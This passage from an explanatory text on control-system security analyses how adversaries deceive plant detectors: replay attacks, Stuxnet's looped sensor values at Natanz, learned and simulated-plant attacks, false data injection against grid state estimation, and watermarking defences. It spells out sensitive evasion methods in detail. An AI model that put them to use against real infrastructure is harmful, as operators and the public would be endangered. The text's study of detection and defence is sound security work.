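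It may seem that the residual should reveal the replay. The controller predicts each reading from its own latest estimate, which has nothing to do with last week's tape. But the estimate soon adjusts to the tape, because the tank's controller keeps so little of its previous estimate:

x̂[k] = 0.16x̂[k−1] + 0.597y[k].

Let y′[k] denote the recorded readings and x̂′[k] the estimates that the controller formed from them at the time. Those estimates followed the same equation. During the replay the readings are again y′[k], so subtracting one equation from the other removes them:

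x̂[k] − x̂′[k] = 0.16(x̂[k−1] − x̂′[k−1]).

The gap between the present estimate and the corresponding estimate from the recording therefore shrinks to 16 per cent of its size at each step. The prediction is 0.4 times the last estimate, so the residual differs from its recorded counterpart by 0.4 times the last gap. If the gap is 3 cm when the replay begins, the first residual is off by 1.2 cm, the next by 0.19 cm and the third by 0.03 cm. After that, the residuals the detector checks are almost the same as last week's, which were normal.

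The switch to replayed readings is also hard to detect. Estimates from two unrelated moments typically differ by about 1.5 cm, which raises the chance of an alarm at the first replayed reading from 5 per cent to about 6.5 per cent. By the second reading, the chance is back to 5 per cent.

Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli found the general condition in 2009. Liu, Mo and Johansson, in *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, state it for a linear plant with any number of sensors, in terms of the matrix

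𝒜 = (A + BL)(I − KC).

A describes how the plant's state changes by itself, B describes how commands affect it, L is the controller's rule, K is the filter's gain, C describes what the sensors measure, and I is the identity matrix. For the tank, 𝒜 is (0.9 − 0.5)(1 − 0.597), or about 0.16. The detection rate falls to the false-alarm rate if 𝒜 is stable, meaning that repeated multiplication by it shrinks any gap toward zero, and goes to one if 𝒜 is unstable. *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021) reaches the same result for plants that change continuously.

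A single tank cannot provide this protection. If its controller works, the first bracket lies between −1 and 1, and the second lies between 0 and 1, so the product always shrinks the gap. With more than one quantity to control, the product can be unstable even though the controller and the filter both work. Take a cart with position s and speed q:

s[k+1] = s[k] + q[k] + 0.5w[k]

q[k+1] = q[k] + u[k] + w[k].

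A sensor measures the position, and both its error and the random push w[k] have a variance of 1. The controller uses u[k] = −ŝ[k] − 2q̂[k], which would bring an undisturbed cart to rest at the mark in two steps. The Kalman gains are 0.75 for position and 0.5 for speed. After the first replayed reading, the gap changes sign and grows by a quarter at every step, so after 20 more steps it is more than 80 times as large. The residuals and commands also become enormous, because this controller and its filter are unstable without genuine feedback from the cart. Engineers tend to avoid such designs, so an operator should assume that a replay will go undetected unless somebody has calculated 𝒜.

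Replayed readings also fail to respond to changes made since the recording. If the operators have lowered the tank's mark by 10 cm, the old readings hover 10 cm above the new mark, and the mean residual settles at about 7 cm, well past the alarm threshold. A watermark, a small secret variation in the commands that a later section describes, relies on the same weakness.

A looped recording also repeats its noise exactly. With the 4,096-step converter described earlier, two unrelated readings of the tank match about one time in a hundred. Twenty matches in a row will practically never happen by chance, so searching the log for repeated sequences, a step the residual test does not include, would find the loop.

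The recording may also disagree with a sensor that the adversary has left alone. Teixeira and colleagues tested this on their four tanks by staging a theft of water from one of the upper tanks. They began to replay one sensor's readings at about 90 seconds, opened the tap at 100 seconds and closed it at 180 seconds, by which time the tank was empty. They kept the replay going until about 280 seconds, when the levels had recovered. The residual never crossed the threshold. The second sensor sent genuine readings throughout, and the attack worked only because they knew the pipework well enough to pick a tank whose loss would affect only the sensor they were replaying.

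### Stuxnet

The best-known replay attack took place at the uranium enrichment facility at Natanz in Iran. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) reconstructs the actions of the malware, Stuxnet, from its code and from photographs and film of the control rooms. Stuxnet contains two separate attacks on the facility's centrifuges, and each attack deceived the operators in a different way.

The earlier attack raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. The centrifuges were unreliable, so Iran had built a protection system to keep production going when individual ones failed. Valves isolated any centrifuge that vibrated too much. The centrifuges worked in groups called stages, and each stage had an exhaust valve that released gas if the pressure rose too high.

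Stuxnet inserted itself into the controllers of this protection system, between the legitimate program and the electrical signals. Most of the time it passed the signals on unchanged. When a particular combination of process conditions occurred, it recorded 21 seconds of sensor values and played them back in a loop. The legitimate program kept running on these false inputs, and the control-room screens and software alarms received the same loop. Meanwhile, Stuxnet closed valves so that gas kept flowing into the centrifuges but could not leave.

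The legitimate program's commands no longer had any effect, so the controller was as cut off as Putnam's brain. Its input was closer to a 21-second version of Harman's tape.

The attackers needed more than the loop, because separate pressure controllers operated the exhaust valves using their own sensors and would have let the gas out. Langner thinks Stuxnet changed the calibration of these sensors so that the controllers treated any pressure as normal, though he isn't certain. The attackers had to do the same to the sensors on the main gas lines, because the blocked flow would have produced abnormal pressures there and triggered an alarm. They therefore combined two of the entry points from the previous section, the controller's memory and the calibration table.

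Stuxnet also shows that hiding damage can take much less knowledge than causing it. The 21-second loop required no model of the centrifuges, but damaging them required detailed knowledge of the valves, pressures and layout. Langner argues that the attackers must have tested the malware on a working copy of the centrifuge installation with real uranium gas. Even a small change in the facility's configuration could have made the attack fail.

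The later attack, from 2009, changed the speed of the rotors. It sped them up from their normal 63,000 revolutions per minute to 84,600 for fifteen minutes. About a month later it slowed them almost to a stop, at 120 revolutions per minute, and brought them back up to speed, which took fifty minutes in all.

Stuxnet's rotor-speed attack recorded nothing. It suspended the legitimate program, which normally copied the current speeds into the controller's memory, so any display that read this memory would have kept showing the speeds from just before the attack. Rotor speed is constant in normal operation, so an operator would have expected unchanging numbers, and a test for missing noise would have been of little use. Many accounts say that Stuxnet replayed recorded readings during this attack as well, which Langner calls the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet. Paul Marks, for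 example, writes in Communications of the ACM that the worm recorded pressures, temperatures and rotor speeds and played them back.

This attack was easier to detect than the earlier one. Langner thinks experienced engineers would eventually have noticed a program that stopped for up to an hour, if they had reason to look at it. Staff in the hall could also have heard the attack if they had taken off their ear protection, because a group of 164 centrifuges makes a noticeably different sound as it slows from 63,000 to 120 revolutions per minute and speeds up again.

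Langner's account of how Stuxnet worked is better supported than anyone's account of the damage it did, because the code is available for study. Marks writes that Stuxnet destroyed almost 1,000 centrifuges. Langner points out that no outsider knows how many controllers it infected, and that the problems at Natanz in 2009 could in theory have had another cause.

### Learning the plant by watching

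An adversary with a model of the plant can produce readings that respond to the controller's commands, which a recording cannot do. *Learning-based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khojasteh, Khina and colleagues, 2018) studies an adversary who starts without the full model and learns it from the signals.

Their basic plant is the tank with a perfect gauge. The adversary knows the form of the equation and the size of the disturbances, but not the factor of 0.9. For L steps they only watch. At each step, the next level minus the command equals the unknown factor times the present level, plus a disturbance. The method of least squares combines these observations into an estimate:

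â = Σ(x[k+1] − u[k])x[k] / Σx[k]².

The adversary then takes over. They send their own commands to the plant and give the controller invented readings f[k], which they compute from its real commands:

f[k+1] = âf[k] + u[k] + w′[k],

where w′[k] is random noise with the same variance as the real disturbance. The controller knows the true factor, and its detector calculates

f[k+1] − 0.9f[k] − u[k] = w′[k] + (â − 0.9)f[k].

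If the readings were genuine, the remainders would consist only of a disturbance with variance 1. The detector averages the squares of the remainders and raises an alarm if their average differs from 1 by more than a tolerance δ. In the long run, the adversary's error, â − 0.9, adds (â − 0.9)²/β to the average, where 1/β is the mean square of the invented readings. The adversary passes if the absolute value of the error is smaller than √(δβ).

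This test allows large errors. With 800 readings, a tolerance of 0.1 gives a false-alarm rate of about 5 per cent. For the tank, β is about 0.84, so the adversary can be wrong by about 0.29. An adversary who thought that 35 per cent of any deviation disappeared at each step, when the true figure is 10 per cent, would still pass.

Khojasteh and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the adversary's chance of passing is at least

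1 − 2/(1 + δβ)^(L/2).

With the tank's figures, the formula guarantees a success rate of 11 per cent after watching for 20 steps, 73 per cent after 50 and 96 per cent after 100. Below 18 steps it gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing, but the real chance of success can be much higher. In simulations of a similar plant, an adversary who had watched for only 8 steps succeeded more often than a replay attacker with a 20-step recording. This is probably partly because the recording contains only 20 disturbances, however often it repeats. The average of their squares falls between 0.9 and 1.1 only about a quarter of the time, so most recordings this short fail the test.

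They also derive an upper limit on the chance of passing the variance test, whatever learning method the adversary uses. If the factor could at first be anything between −R and R with equal probability, the limit is

(information gained in bits + 1) / log₂(R/√(δβ)).

The denominator is roughly the number of bits needed to locate the factor to within the permitted error. With R = 10 and a permitted error of 0.29, it is about 5.1 bits. An adversary whose observations revealed only 2 bits about the factor would succeed at most 59 per cent of the time.

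The guaranteed success rates depend on a rather weak detector. The controller could apply the adversary's own least-squares formula to the invented readings. With 800 readings, it would estimate the false factor with a typical error of about 0.035, so a factor of 0.65 in place of 0.9 would be easy to detect. To pass this test, the adversary would have to watch for roughly as long as the detector does. *Learning-based attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Rangi, Khojasteh and Franceschetti, 2020) studies this relation more generally and derives a minimum learning time for an adversary who wants to keep the controller undecided for a given period.

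The controller can also try to make the plant harder to learn. In a simulation by Khojasteh and colleagues, adding strong random variations to the commands lowered the adversary's success rate. They caution that strong variations can also speed up learning with some methods, because the adversary sees more of how the plant responds.

An adversary who is only watching changes no signals, so operators can't detect the learning phase from the readings. But the adversary learns only what the plant does during that time. A model learned from a half-full tank in calm weather may be wrong when heavy rain changes the inflow, and it goes out of date when a worn pump is replaced.

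### Simulating the plant

If the adversary's factor â is exactly 0.9, the term (â − 0.9)f[k] is zero, leaving only the noise w′[k]. The invented readings then have the same statistics as the tank's real readings and respond correctly to every command. This is the simplest form of the simulated-plant attack. Khojasteh, Khina and colleagues, in *Authentication of cyber-physical systems under learning-based attacks*, describe the adversary as "a fictitious plant for the controller" and a malicious controller for the plant.

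Roy Smith described a more economical version in 2011, in *A Decoupled Feedback Structure for Covertly Appropriating Networked Control Systems*. The adversary leaves the gauge connected, adds a command of their own to the controller's, and removes the effect of the added command from the readings. Suppose they want the tank 20 cm too full. They add 2 cm to every command and compute how much this has raised the level so far:

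s[k+1] = 0.9s[k] + 2, starting from s[0] = 0.

After 22 steps s is about 18 cm, and it approaches 20 cm. At each step the adversary subtracts s[k] from the gauge's reading. Because the tank is linear, the true level is s[k] higher than it would have been without the attack, so the subtraction leaves exactly the reading the gauge would have given had there been no attack. The adversary doesn't have to simulate noise, because the real noise is still in the reading.

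Teixeira and colleagues place this attack at the top of all three scales, with access to every sensor and actuator channel and full knowledge of the plant, the controller and the detector. But the calculation above uses only knowledge of the plant, namely the factor 0.9 and the effect of a command. The adversary doesn't need to know the controller's rule or the detector's threshold.

It does need an accurate model, and a larger displacement requires a more accurate one. Suppose the adversary uses 0.89 in place of 0.9. Their calculated s approaches 18.2 cm, and the error acts on the readings like an unexplained inflow of 0.18 cm per step. This shifts the mean residual by about 0.29 cm, which is far too little to notice in a single reading, but an average of 120 residuals would typically be about two standard errors from zero. The plainer version tolerates larger errors because its simulated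 level stays near the mark, so the error in the factor multiplies a small number.

A linear model also fails when the plant reaches a physical limit. Teixeira and colleagues ran a related attack on their four tanks that altered only the pump commands, using an exact linear model to choose commands that would barely affect the sensor readings. One tank ran dry about 25 seconds into the attack, before the alarm went off. A pump reached its limit shortly afterwards, and the residual then rose sharply past the alarm threshold.

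Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues warn in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems* that a detector that only observes can be ineffective against an adversary with a model of the system and access to the right channels. If the adversary has a perfect model and controls every channel, the attack is undetectable from the readings, as the next section proves. The adversary must still falsify the signal from every sensor that the added command affects. For example, a float switch near the tank's rim, wired to its own alarm, would set off that alarm when the liquid reached it, whatever the gauge showed.

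## Why the readings alone cannot reveal the deception

An operator can detect a false signal from the readings alone only if some test gives a different result when the readings are false. No such test exists against the most capable adversary. The proof uses little more than the rule for multiplying probabilities, but it requires strong assumptions, and if any of them fails, the operator has a chance of noticing the attack.

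### Two records with the same probabilities

Imagine that the controller stores every reading it receives and every command it sends. In honest operation, the plant and the controller take turns to extend this record. The plant and its gauge determine how probable each possible next reading is, given the earlier readings and commands. The controller's rule does the same for the next command, which it may fix completely or leave partly to chance. The probability of a whole record is the product of these steps:

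P(record) = p(y[1]) × q(u[1] | y[1]) × p(y[2] | y[1], u[1]) × q(u[2] | y[1], u[1], y[2]) × …

The factors p describe the plant and gauge, the factors q describe the controller, and the vertical bar means "given". (Readings are continuous quantities, so strictly speaking these are probability densities.)

Now an adversary replaces every reading, sees every command and simulates the plant exactly, including its random disturbances and the gauge's errors.

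1. The first simulated reading has the same probabilities as a first genuine reading, so p(y[1]) stays the same.
2. The adversary has not altered the controller, which responds to any given reading as it always did, so q stays the same.
3. The simulated plant receives the command and responds with the same probabilities as the real plant, so the next p stays the same.
4. This repeats at every later step. Each possible record is therefore exactly as probable under attack as in honest operation.

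In statistical terms, the commands and readings have the same joint distribution in both cases.

Any test, however complicated, divides the possible records into those that raise an alarm and those that do not. Its false-alarm rate is the total probability of the alarm-raising records in honest operation. Those records have the same total probability under attack, so the test raises an alarm exactly as often. The tank's detector has a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, so it also detects this attack 5 per cent of the time. Lowering its threshold until the false-alarm rate reached 20 per cent would raise the detection rate to 20 per cent, but so would raising alarms at random 20 per cent of the time. The same is true of a neural network trained on years of data, or of an experienced operator studying the chart.

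Khazraei and Pajic (2023), in *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks*, define stealth by this property, that no detector can do better than a random guess. This is much stronger than passing one particular test. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) describes "zero-alarm" attacks, which always keep a detector below its threshold. An operator might notice the lack of alarms, since the tank's detector has only a 0.6 per cent chance of going a hundred genuine readings without a false alarm. The same paper's "hidden" attacks raise alarms at the usual rate, but the residuals can still be distributed abnormally on either side of the threshold, so a second test might detect them, though it could not detect an exact simulation.

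### What a million normal readings are worth

An operator may feel that a long run of normal readings must count for something. Bayes' rule shows how much:

odds of attack afterwards = odds of attack beforehand × P(record | attack) / P(record | no attack).

Suppose the operator starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000 that someone is running an exact simulation. Any record of readings is as likely under the simulation as under the real system, so the ratio of those two probabilities is always 1, and after a million readings the operator's probability is still 1 in 10,000.

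Even a slight difference between false and genuine readings would eventually add up to evidence of an attack. If each reading were on average 1 per cent more probable under an attack than without one, about 930 readings would raise the odds of an attack from 1 in 10,000 to even. With an exact simulation, the readings are equally probable either way, so the odds stay at 1 in 10,000 however many readings arrive.

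Normal readings do count as evidence against clumsier attacks. Suppose that adversaries capable of an exact simulation accounted for only a tenth of the original 1 in 10,000 probability of an attack, and that all other attackers would have given themselves away within a month. After a month of normal readings, the probability of an attack falls to about 1 in 100,000 and stays there however long the readings remain normal.

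Evidence from sources other than the gauge can still change the estimated probability of an attack. If a broken seal on the cable cabinet is 50 times more likely with an attack than without one, finding it would raise the probability from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 200. The operator may also have good reasons, independent of the gauge, for starting with a low probability, such as locked doors and a plant nobody has a motive to attack.

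### Undetectable attacks and hidden behaviour

Control theorists often state the problem without probabilities. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, consider a linear plant without noise, an attacker who knows everything about it, and a monitor that knows the plant's equations and receives all its measurements. An attack is undetectable if the plant could have produced the same measurements without an attack, from some starting state:

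y(x₁, a, t) = y(x₂, 0, t) at every time t.

The left side is the output at time t of a plant that started in state x₁ and is under attack a. The right side is the output of the same plant with no attack, starting from x₂. The state is the set of numbers, such as the level of the tank, that summarises the plant's past. Known commands do not appear because in a linear plant they add the same amount to both sides.

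For example, if a noise-free tank starts 5 cm above the mark, the adversary can subtract 5 × 0.9ᵏ cm from the reading at step k. The readings are then exactly what the gauge would have shown if the tank had started at the mark, so no monitor can use them to distinguish the two cases.

The definition leads to a simple condition when the adversary falsifies some sensors and leaves the others, and the commands, alone. Let x[k+1] = Ax[k] describe the plant, let the matrix H describe what the honest sensors measure, and let F describe what the falsified sensors would measure if left alone. After k steps from x₁, the honest sensors show HAᵏx₁, and the falsified ones show FAᵏx₁ + a[k], where a[k] is the false amount. To match an honest plant that started at x₂, both sets of readings must agree with it:

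HAᵏx₁ = HAᵏx₂ and FAᵏx₁ + a[k] = FAᵏx₂.

With d = x₂ − x₁, these become

HAᵏd = 0 and a[k] = FAᵏd, for every k.

The vector d is the difference between where the plant appears to have started and where it really started. The first equation requires that this difference never affect the honest sensors' readings. The second gives the false amounts the adversary must add, which evolve according to the plant's own dynamics. An undetectable attack of this kind therefore exists exactly when some behaviour of the plant is invisible to the honest sensors but visible to a falsified one. Engineers call a plant observable from a set of sensors if no two starting states give the same readings on them. If the plant is observable from all its sensors together, an undetectable attack exists exactly when the plant is not observable from the honest ones alone. If the adversary controls every sensor, there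 is no first equation to satisfy and any d works.

Two tanks show how much the layout matters. An upper tank drains into a lower one, each has a gauge, and the deviations follow

lower[k+1] = 0.9 lower[k] + 0.1 upper[k]

upper[k+1] = 0.9 upper[k].

If the adversary falsifies the lower gauge, the upper gauge cannot reveal it, because nothing in the lower tank affects the upper one. If the adversary falsifies the upper gauge, a false difference of 10 cm should change the level in the lower tank by 1 cm at the next step, and the lower gauge will show that it didn't. Any attack on the upper gauge alone can therefore be detected, so an operator who could protect only one gauge should protect the lower one.

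An attacker who controls an actuator as well as a sensor can hide more. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2015), in *Control-Theoretic Methods for Cyberphysical Security*, model the theft of water from a reservoir in a network with seven pressure sensors. The thief falsifies the reservoir's sensor and adjusts a nearby pump to keep the pressure elsewhere constant, so the other six sensors work correctly but show nothing unusual. The thief needs to know how the reservoir affects the pump's junction, but doesn't need a model of the other pipes. A flow meter between the reservoir and the pump would expose the theft, unless the thief falsified its readings too. In a second example, attackers alter the electrical load at two points of a grid with three generators. Two generators become unstable, but the only monitored one stays steady, so the readings are all genuine and don't reveal the instability.

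In the noise-free tank, the false difference shrinks by a tenth at every step, so an undetectable attack on the gauge alone soon fades. *From Control System Security Indices to Attack Identifiability* (Sandberg and Teixeira, 2016) shows that an undetectable sensor attack on an undisturbed linear plant lasts only if it follows a motion of the plant that does not die out. Noise removes this protection, because an adversary can invent disturbances for the simulated tank, which then wanders independently of the real one indefinitely. Pasqualetti and colleagues note that every undetectable attack on a noise-free plant also works on the noisy version, and that noise allows additional attacks that imitate the noise's statistics.

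### False data in a power grid

Power companies had a version of this problem before control theorists worked out the general one. A control centre cannot measure everything about a grid, so it calculates the grid's state from meters. In the simplest model the unknowns are voltage angles, which describe how far the alternating voltage at each point runs ahead of or behind a reference point. The power that flows along a line depends on the difference between the angles at its ends. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, write this as

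z = Hx + e,

where z holds the meter readings, x the unknown angles and e the meters' errors. The matrix H now describes all the meters, and it depends on how the lines connect and on their electrical properties. The control centre finds the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best, giving more weight to more accurate meters. It then computes the residual z − Hx̂, which here compares the readings with one another at a single moment instead of with a prediction. If the residual is too large, the control centre suspects a bad meter.

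An adversary adds false amounts a = Hc to the readings, where c is any list of errors they would like to see in the estimate. The estimate shifts from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the residual becomes

z + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂.

It has not changed at all, whatever the size of c.

In this example, three points are joined in a triangle. One is the reference, and the other two, A and B, have angles of 5° and 3°. In suitable units, each line carries one unit of power per degree of difference between the angles at its ends. The meters on the three lines should read 5 (A to reference), 3 (B to reference) and 2 (A to B), but small errors make them read 5.1, 2.9 and 1.9. The table shows what happens when an adversary wants A to appear to be at 7°.

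| | Readings | Estimated angles at A and B | Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.1, 2.9, 1.9 | 5.0°, 3.0° | 0.1, −0.1, −0.1 |
| False amount on one meter | 7.1, 2.9, 1.9 | 6.3°, 3.7° | 0.77, −0.77, −0.77 |
| False amounts on two meters, a = Hc | 7.1, 2.9, 3.9 | 7.0°, 3.0° | 0.1, −0.1, −0.1 |

A single false reading increases the residuals almost eightfold because the flows no longer add up. But two matching false readings leave the residuals unchanged, because the flows still describe a possible grid.

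Liu and colleagues prove that with m meters and n unknowns, an adversary who controls more than m − n meters can always find a false vector of this kind. In the triangle, any two of the three meters are enough. In large grids, fewer than m − n meters are often enough because each angle affects only a few of them. In simulations of a standard test grid with 300 connection points and 1,122 meters, falsifying 10 meters was usually enough to set one angle to a chosen false value.

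The attack is harder in practice. The adversary has to know H, which changes whenever staff take a line out of service for maintenance, and the meters are often in protected substations. Liu and colleagues also point out that experienced operators might notice something odd. The linear model is also only an approximation, because the flow on a real line depends on the sine of the angle difference. *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026) observes that the true, nonlinear equations help the operator to detect this attack. In the triangle, the false amounts that moved A by 2° would create an inconsistency of less than 0.01°, far smaller than the meters' errors. Adding 30 to the same two readings would create one of about 0.7°, which the control centre could find. An adversary who used the nonlinear equations would avoid the inconsistency, but would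 have to know more about the grid's present state.

The residual test above checks each set of readings separately, so the adversary can choose a new c at any time. In a test that follows the generators' motion over time, the false angles must also change in a way the generators could have produced. *Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Networks*, by Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, applies such a test to a grid with 14 connection points, where four false meters can fool a test that ignores time. The paper shows that its test detects every attack on the measurements, provided that one angle reading is exact and beyond the attacker's reach. The analysis assumes noise-free measurements and an accurate model of the generators' motion. According to the paper, control centres long lacked both the model and the fast connections such a test needs.

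### Degrees of stealth

A real adversary's simulation will rarely be exact, so it is useful to measure how close it comes. *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta, 2017) calls an attack strictly stealthy if no detector can ever have a detection rate above its false-alarm rate. It grades other attacks by how quickly a detector can improve as readings accumulate. If the share of attacks that the detector may miss is fixed, the best detector's false-alarm rate falls roughly like e^(−εk), where k is the number of readings. A smaller ε means a stealthier attack.

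The grade comes from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is the average, over records produced under attack, of

log [P(record | attack) / P(record | no attack)].

This is the logarithm of the fraction in Bayes' rule, so the divergence is the average evidence that an attack produces. It is zero exactly when the two distributions are the same. If the attack behaves steadily, ε is the divergence per reading.

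For the tank, if an attack shifts the mean residual by μ and changes nothing else, the divergence per reading is μ²/(2 × 2.48), where 2.48 is the variance of the residual. The table applies this formula to attacks from earlier sections. The bound for the inexact simulation uses the fact that readings from a noisy gauge contain no more evidence of the attack than the simulated levels themselves.

| Attack on the tank | ε | Readings needed to cut false alarms tenfold |
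|---|---|---|
| A false 5 cm added to genuine readings | 0.12 | 19 |
| 2 cm added to every command and hidden with a factor of 0.89 instead of 0.9 | 0.016 | 140 |
| A simulated tank with a factor of 0.89 instead of 0.9 | below 0.0001 | more than 27,000 |
| An exact simulation | 0 | No number is enough |

At one reading a minute, 27,000 readings take almost 19 days. In theory, any ε above zero eventually leads to detection. In practice, a tank's real factor drifts as pipes clog and pumps wear, and a drift of 0.01 over several weeks would hide the difference. These figures also assume a detector designed for one known attack, and an operator who has to watch for many will need longer.

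Bai and colleagues developed their measure for attackers who alter commands but leave the sensor readings intact. *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* proves that such an attacker cannot make the controller's estimates worse while remaining strictly stealthy. The proof excludes plants in which some combination of commands and starting state is invisible to the sensors, as in the example with the three generators. The result also does not hold when the attacker replaces the readings. An exact simulation is strictly stealthy too, but the controller's estimates then describe the simulated tank instead of the real one.

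### Where the assumptions can fail

The proof required an exact model, but when ε is small, an inexact model can work almost as well. *Detecting Integrity Attacks on Control Systems using a Moving Target Approach* (2017) assumes that the adversary has full knowledge of the model. It describes this assumption as conservative, though learning-based attacks can come close to full knowledge.

The adversary also had to see every command. If they cannot, they may still be able to work the commands out, since the tank's controller computes them from the readings by a fixed rule. The controller can expose a replay by adding a secret variation to its commands, but Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that for linear plants this does not remove any undetectable attack. An adversary who adds their own command and subtracts its effect from the gauge's genuine readings does not need to know what the controller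 sent, because the response to the secret variation is already in those readings. Pasqualetti and colleagues conclude that replay is not the worst case. A secret variation can work only against adversaries who lack a good model, or who both discard the genuine readings and cannot see the commands.

Delay is a more practical weakness. Suppose the adversary's simulation is exact but receives each command one step late, so that each simulated level responds to the previous command instead of the latest one. In the tank, the variance of the residual rises only from 2.48 to 2.80, and the alarm rate from 5 to about 6.5 per cent. However, successive residuals, which should be uncorrelated, now have a correlation of about 0.29. Fifty readings are typically enough to put this two standard errors from zero. The adversary therefore has to be fast as well as accurate, and an operator who checks only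 the size of each residual would miss the best evidence of the delay.

If even one channel is not falsified, the proof no longer applies, because the record then includes readings that the adversary did not generate. Whether those readings reveal anything depends on what can be inferred from them about the system, as with the upper and lower tanks. *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (2026) considers an all-knowing attacker who imitates normal operation, and its defence starts from a set of sensors that this attacker cannot reach.

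### The handover

At some moment, the controller's input switches from genuine readings to false ones. By then the controller has a good estimate of the real level, so the simulation has to start from the tank's level at the switch.

Suppose the simulated tank starts 5 cm higher than the controller predicts but is otherwise realistic. The first residual then averages 5 cm. At each step, the filter removes 59.7 per cent of the error and the tank's dynamics multiply the remainder by 0.9, so the average residual falls to 0.9 × 0.403, or about 36 per cent, of its previous value.

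| Reading after the handover | Mean residual | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5.0 cm | 89% |
| Second | 1.8 cm | 21% |
| Third | 0.7 cm | 7% |
| Later | Close to 0 | Close to 5% |

The standard deviation of a residual is about 1.6 cm, so the first reading stands out, the second might and the third doesn't. Later readings add no evidence. The total divergence over the handover is about 5.8, so a typical handover multiplies the odds of attack by e^5.8, or about 330. An operator who started at odds of 1 in 10,000, and who knew what size of jump to look for and when, would end at about 1 in 30. That is enough to justify checking the tank in person but not to conclude that an attack is happening, particularly since somebody emptying several buckets into the tank would produce the same residuals.

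A 5 cm mismatch is large for a tank whose level has a standard deviation of only 1.3 cm, but an adversary who has been reading the gauge and the commands can avoid it. They run the same Kalman filter as the controller and draw the starting level at random from the filter's distribution of possible levels, which has a standard deviation of 0.77 cm around the estimate. The switch to false readings then causes no telltale jump, and the equal-distribution argument applies from the first false reading. The adversary can also tamper intermittently. *Sequential Detection of Deception Attacks in Networked Control Systems with Watermarking* (2018) notes that the effect of a single false reading on later residuals decays exponentially.

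The operator's best protection here is independent knowledge of the starting state. Chen, Kar and Moura (2015), in *Dynamic Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems with Side Initial State Information*, observe that many undetectable attacks rely on the detector's ignorance of where the plant began. They give the example of a remotely controlled vehicle known to have been at rest when it was switched on, which would contradict a false starting speed. In the earlier equations, the adversary needs a nonzero false difference d. If the operator knows the whole starting state exactly, and the adversary falsifies only sensors on a noise-free plant, the operator can detect any such difference. With noise, the operator's knowledge is never exact and a small d can go undetected. Sandberg and Teixeira note that a mismatched start leaves a fading trace, which the attacker can make as faint as they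 like by starting with a small false signal.

### A small difference that grows

In the tank, a small difference between the real and the apparent level would not matter much, because it dies away. But false readings open the loop, so the controller no longer responds to the real level. In a plant where deviations grow by themselves, nothing then stops the difference from growing.

Suppose the factor were 1.1 instead of 0.9, so that deviations grew by a tenth at each step. Some chemical reactors behave like this, because a hotter mixture reacts faster and releases more heat. For comparison, keep the tank's units and noise, and assume that the controller's rule is suitable for such a plant. The adversary leaves the gauge connected and subtracts 1 cm from the first reading, 1.1 cm from the second, 1.21 cm from the third and so on. The apparent level, which is the real level minus this amount,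 obeys the same equation as the real level. The controller therefore keeps the apparent level near the mark as usual. The real level differs from it by 1.1ᵏ cm:

| Steps | Difference between real and apparent level |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 cm |
| 10 | 2.6 cm |
| 25 | 10.8 cm |
| 50 | 117 cm |

The adversary has altered only the gauge's signal and has sent no commands. The mean residuals at the handover are about 1, 0.4 and 0.2 cm, against a standard deviation of about 1.7 cm. All the readings together typically multiply the odds of attack by only 1.2. If the adversary instead disconnected the gauge and ran an exact simulation with its own random disturbances, even a smooth handover would not limit the harm, because the differing disturbances would push the real and simulated levels apart. After 50 steps, the difference between the levels would have a standard deviation of about 3.6 m.

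Pasqualetti and colleagues list the subtraction method, which hides an unstable motion of the plant from the sensors, as a known type of attack. Khazraei and Pajic extend the idea to nonlinear plants in which the adversary falsifies every sensor. They consider two copies of a system that start in slightly different states. If the copies converge exponentially fast under the controller but move apart when the plant runs on its own, some attack can cause large deviations without any detector finding it. Most plants that need a controller to keep them stable meet this condition, and the better the controller works, the faster the traces of the switch from true to false readings disappear. For a linear plant, the attacker needs to know only how the state evolves and what the sensors measure. With less exact knowledge of a nonlinear plant, the attack can still work under further conditions, but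 it becomes easier to detect as the errors in the attacker's model grow.

An attacker does not always need to control every sensor. In *False data injection attacks in control systems*, Mo and Sinopoli (2010) derived a necessary and sufficient condition for an attacker who controls only some of the sensors to destabilise a plant without triggering its failure detector. They later marked one of the paper's proofs as incorrect, but they maintain that the theorem is true and have supplied a new proof sketch.

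The adversary risks detection again when the attack ends. If they reconnected the genuine gauge after 50 steps, the next reading would jump by 117 cm, and even the simplest detector would raise an alarm.

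## Test the readings by acting on the plant

A replay passes the residual test because the controller soon repeats the commands it sent during the recording. In a 2009 paper, Mo and Sinopoli worked out when this happens and proposed that the controller do something the adversary cannot foresee, as Dennett's victim on the beach could try to do by wiggling a finger.

### A secret in the commands

Engineers call the remedy a physical watermark. For the tank it takes three steps:

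1. Before each command, the controller draws a random number φ[k] from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance Q, and keeps it secret.
2. It adds this number to the command, so that u[k] = −0.5x̂[k] + φ[k].
3. It predicts the next reading from the whole command, including φ[k], and checks whether the reading agrees.

Suppose the estimate is 2.0 cm and the secret number is 0.8. The command is −1.0 + 0.8 = −0.2, and the prediction is 0.9 × 2.0 − 0.2 = 1.6 cm. The real tank receives the extra 0.8 cm, so genuine readings scatter around 1.6 cm. Now suppose the reading comes from a recording made when the estimate was also 2.0 cm but the secret number was −0.5. Such readings scatter around 0.3 cm, so the residual averages −1.3 cm.

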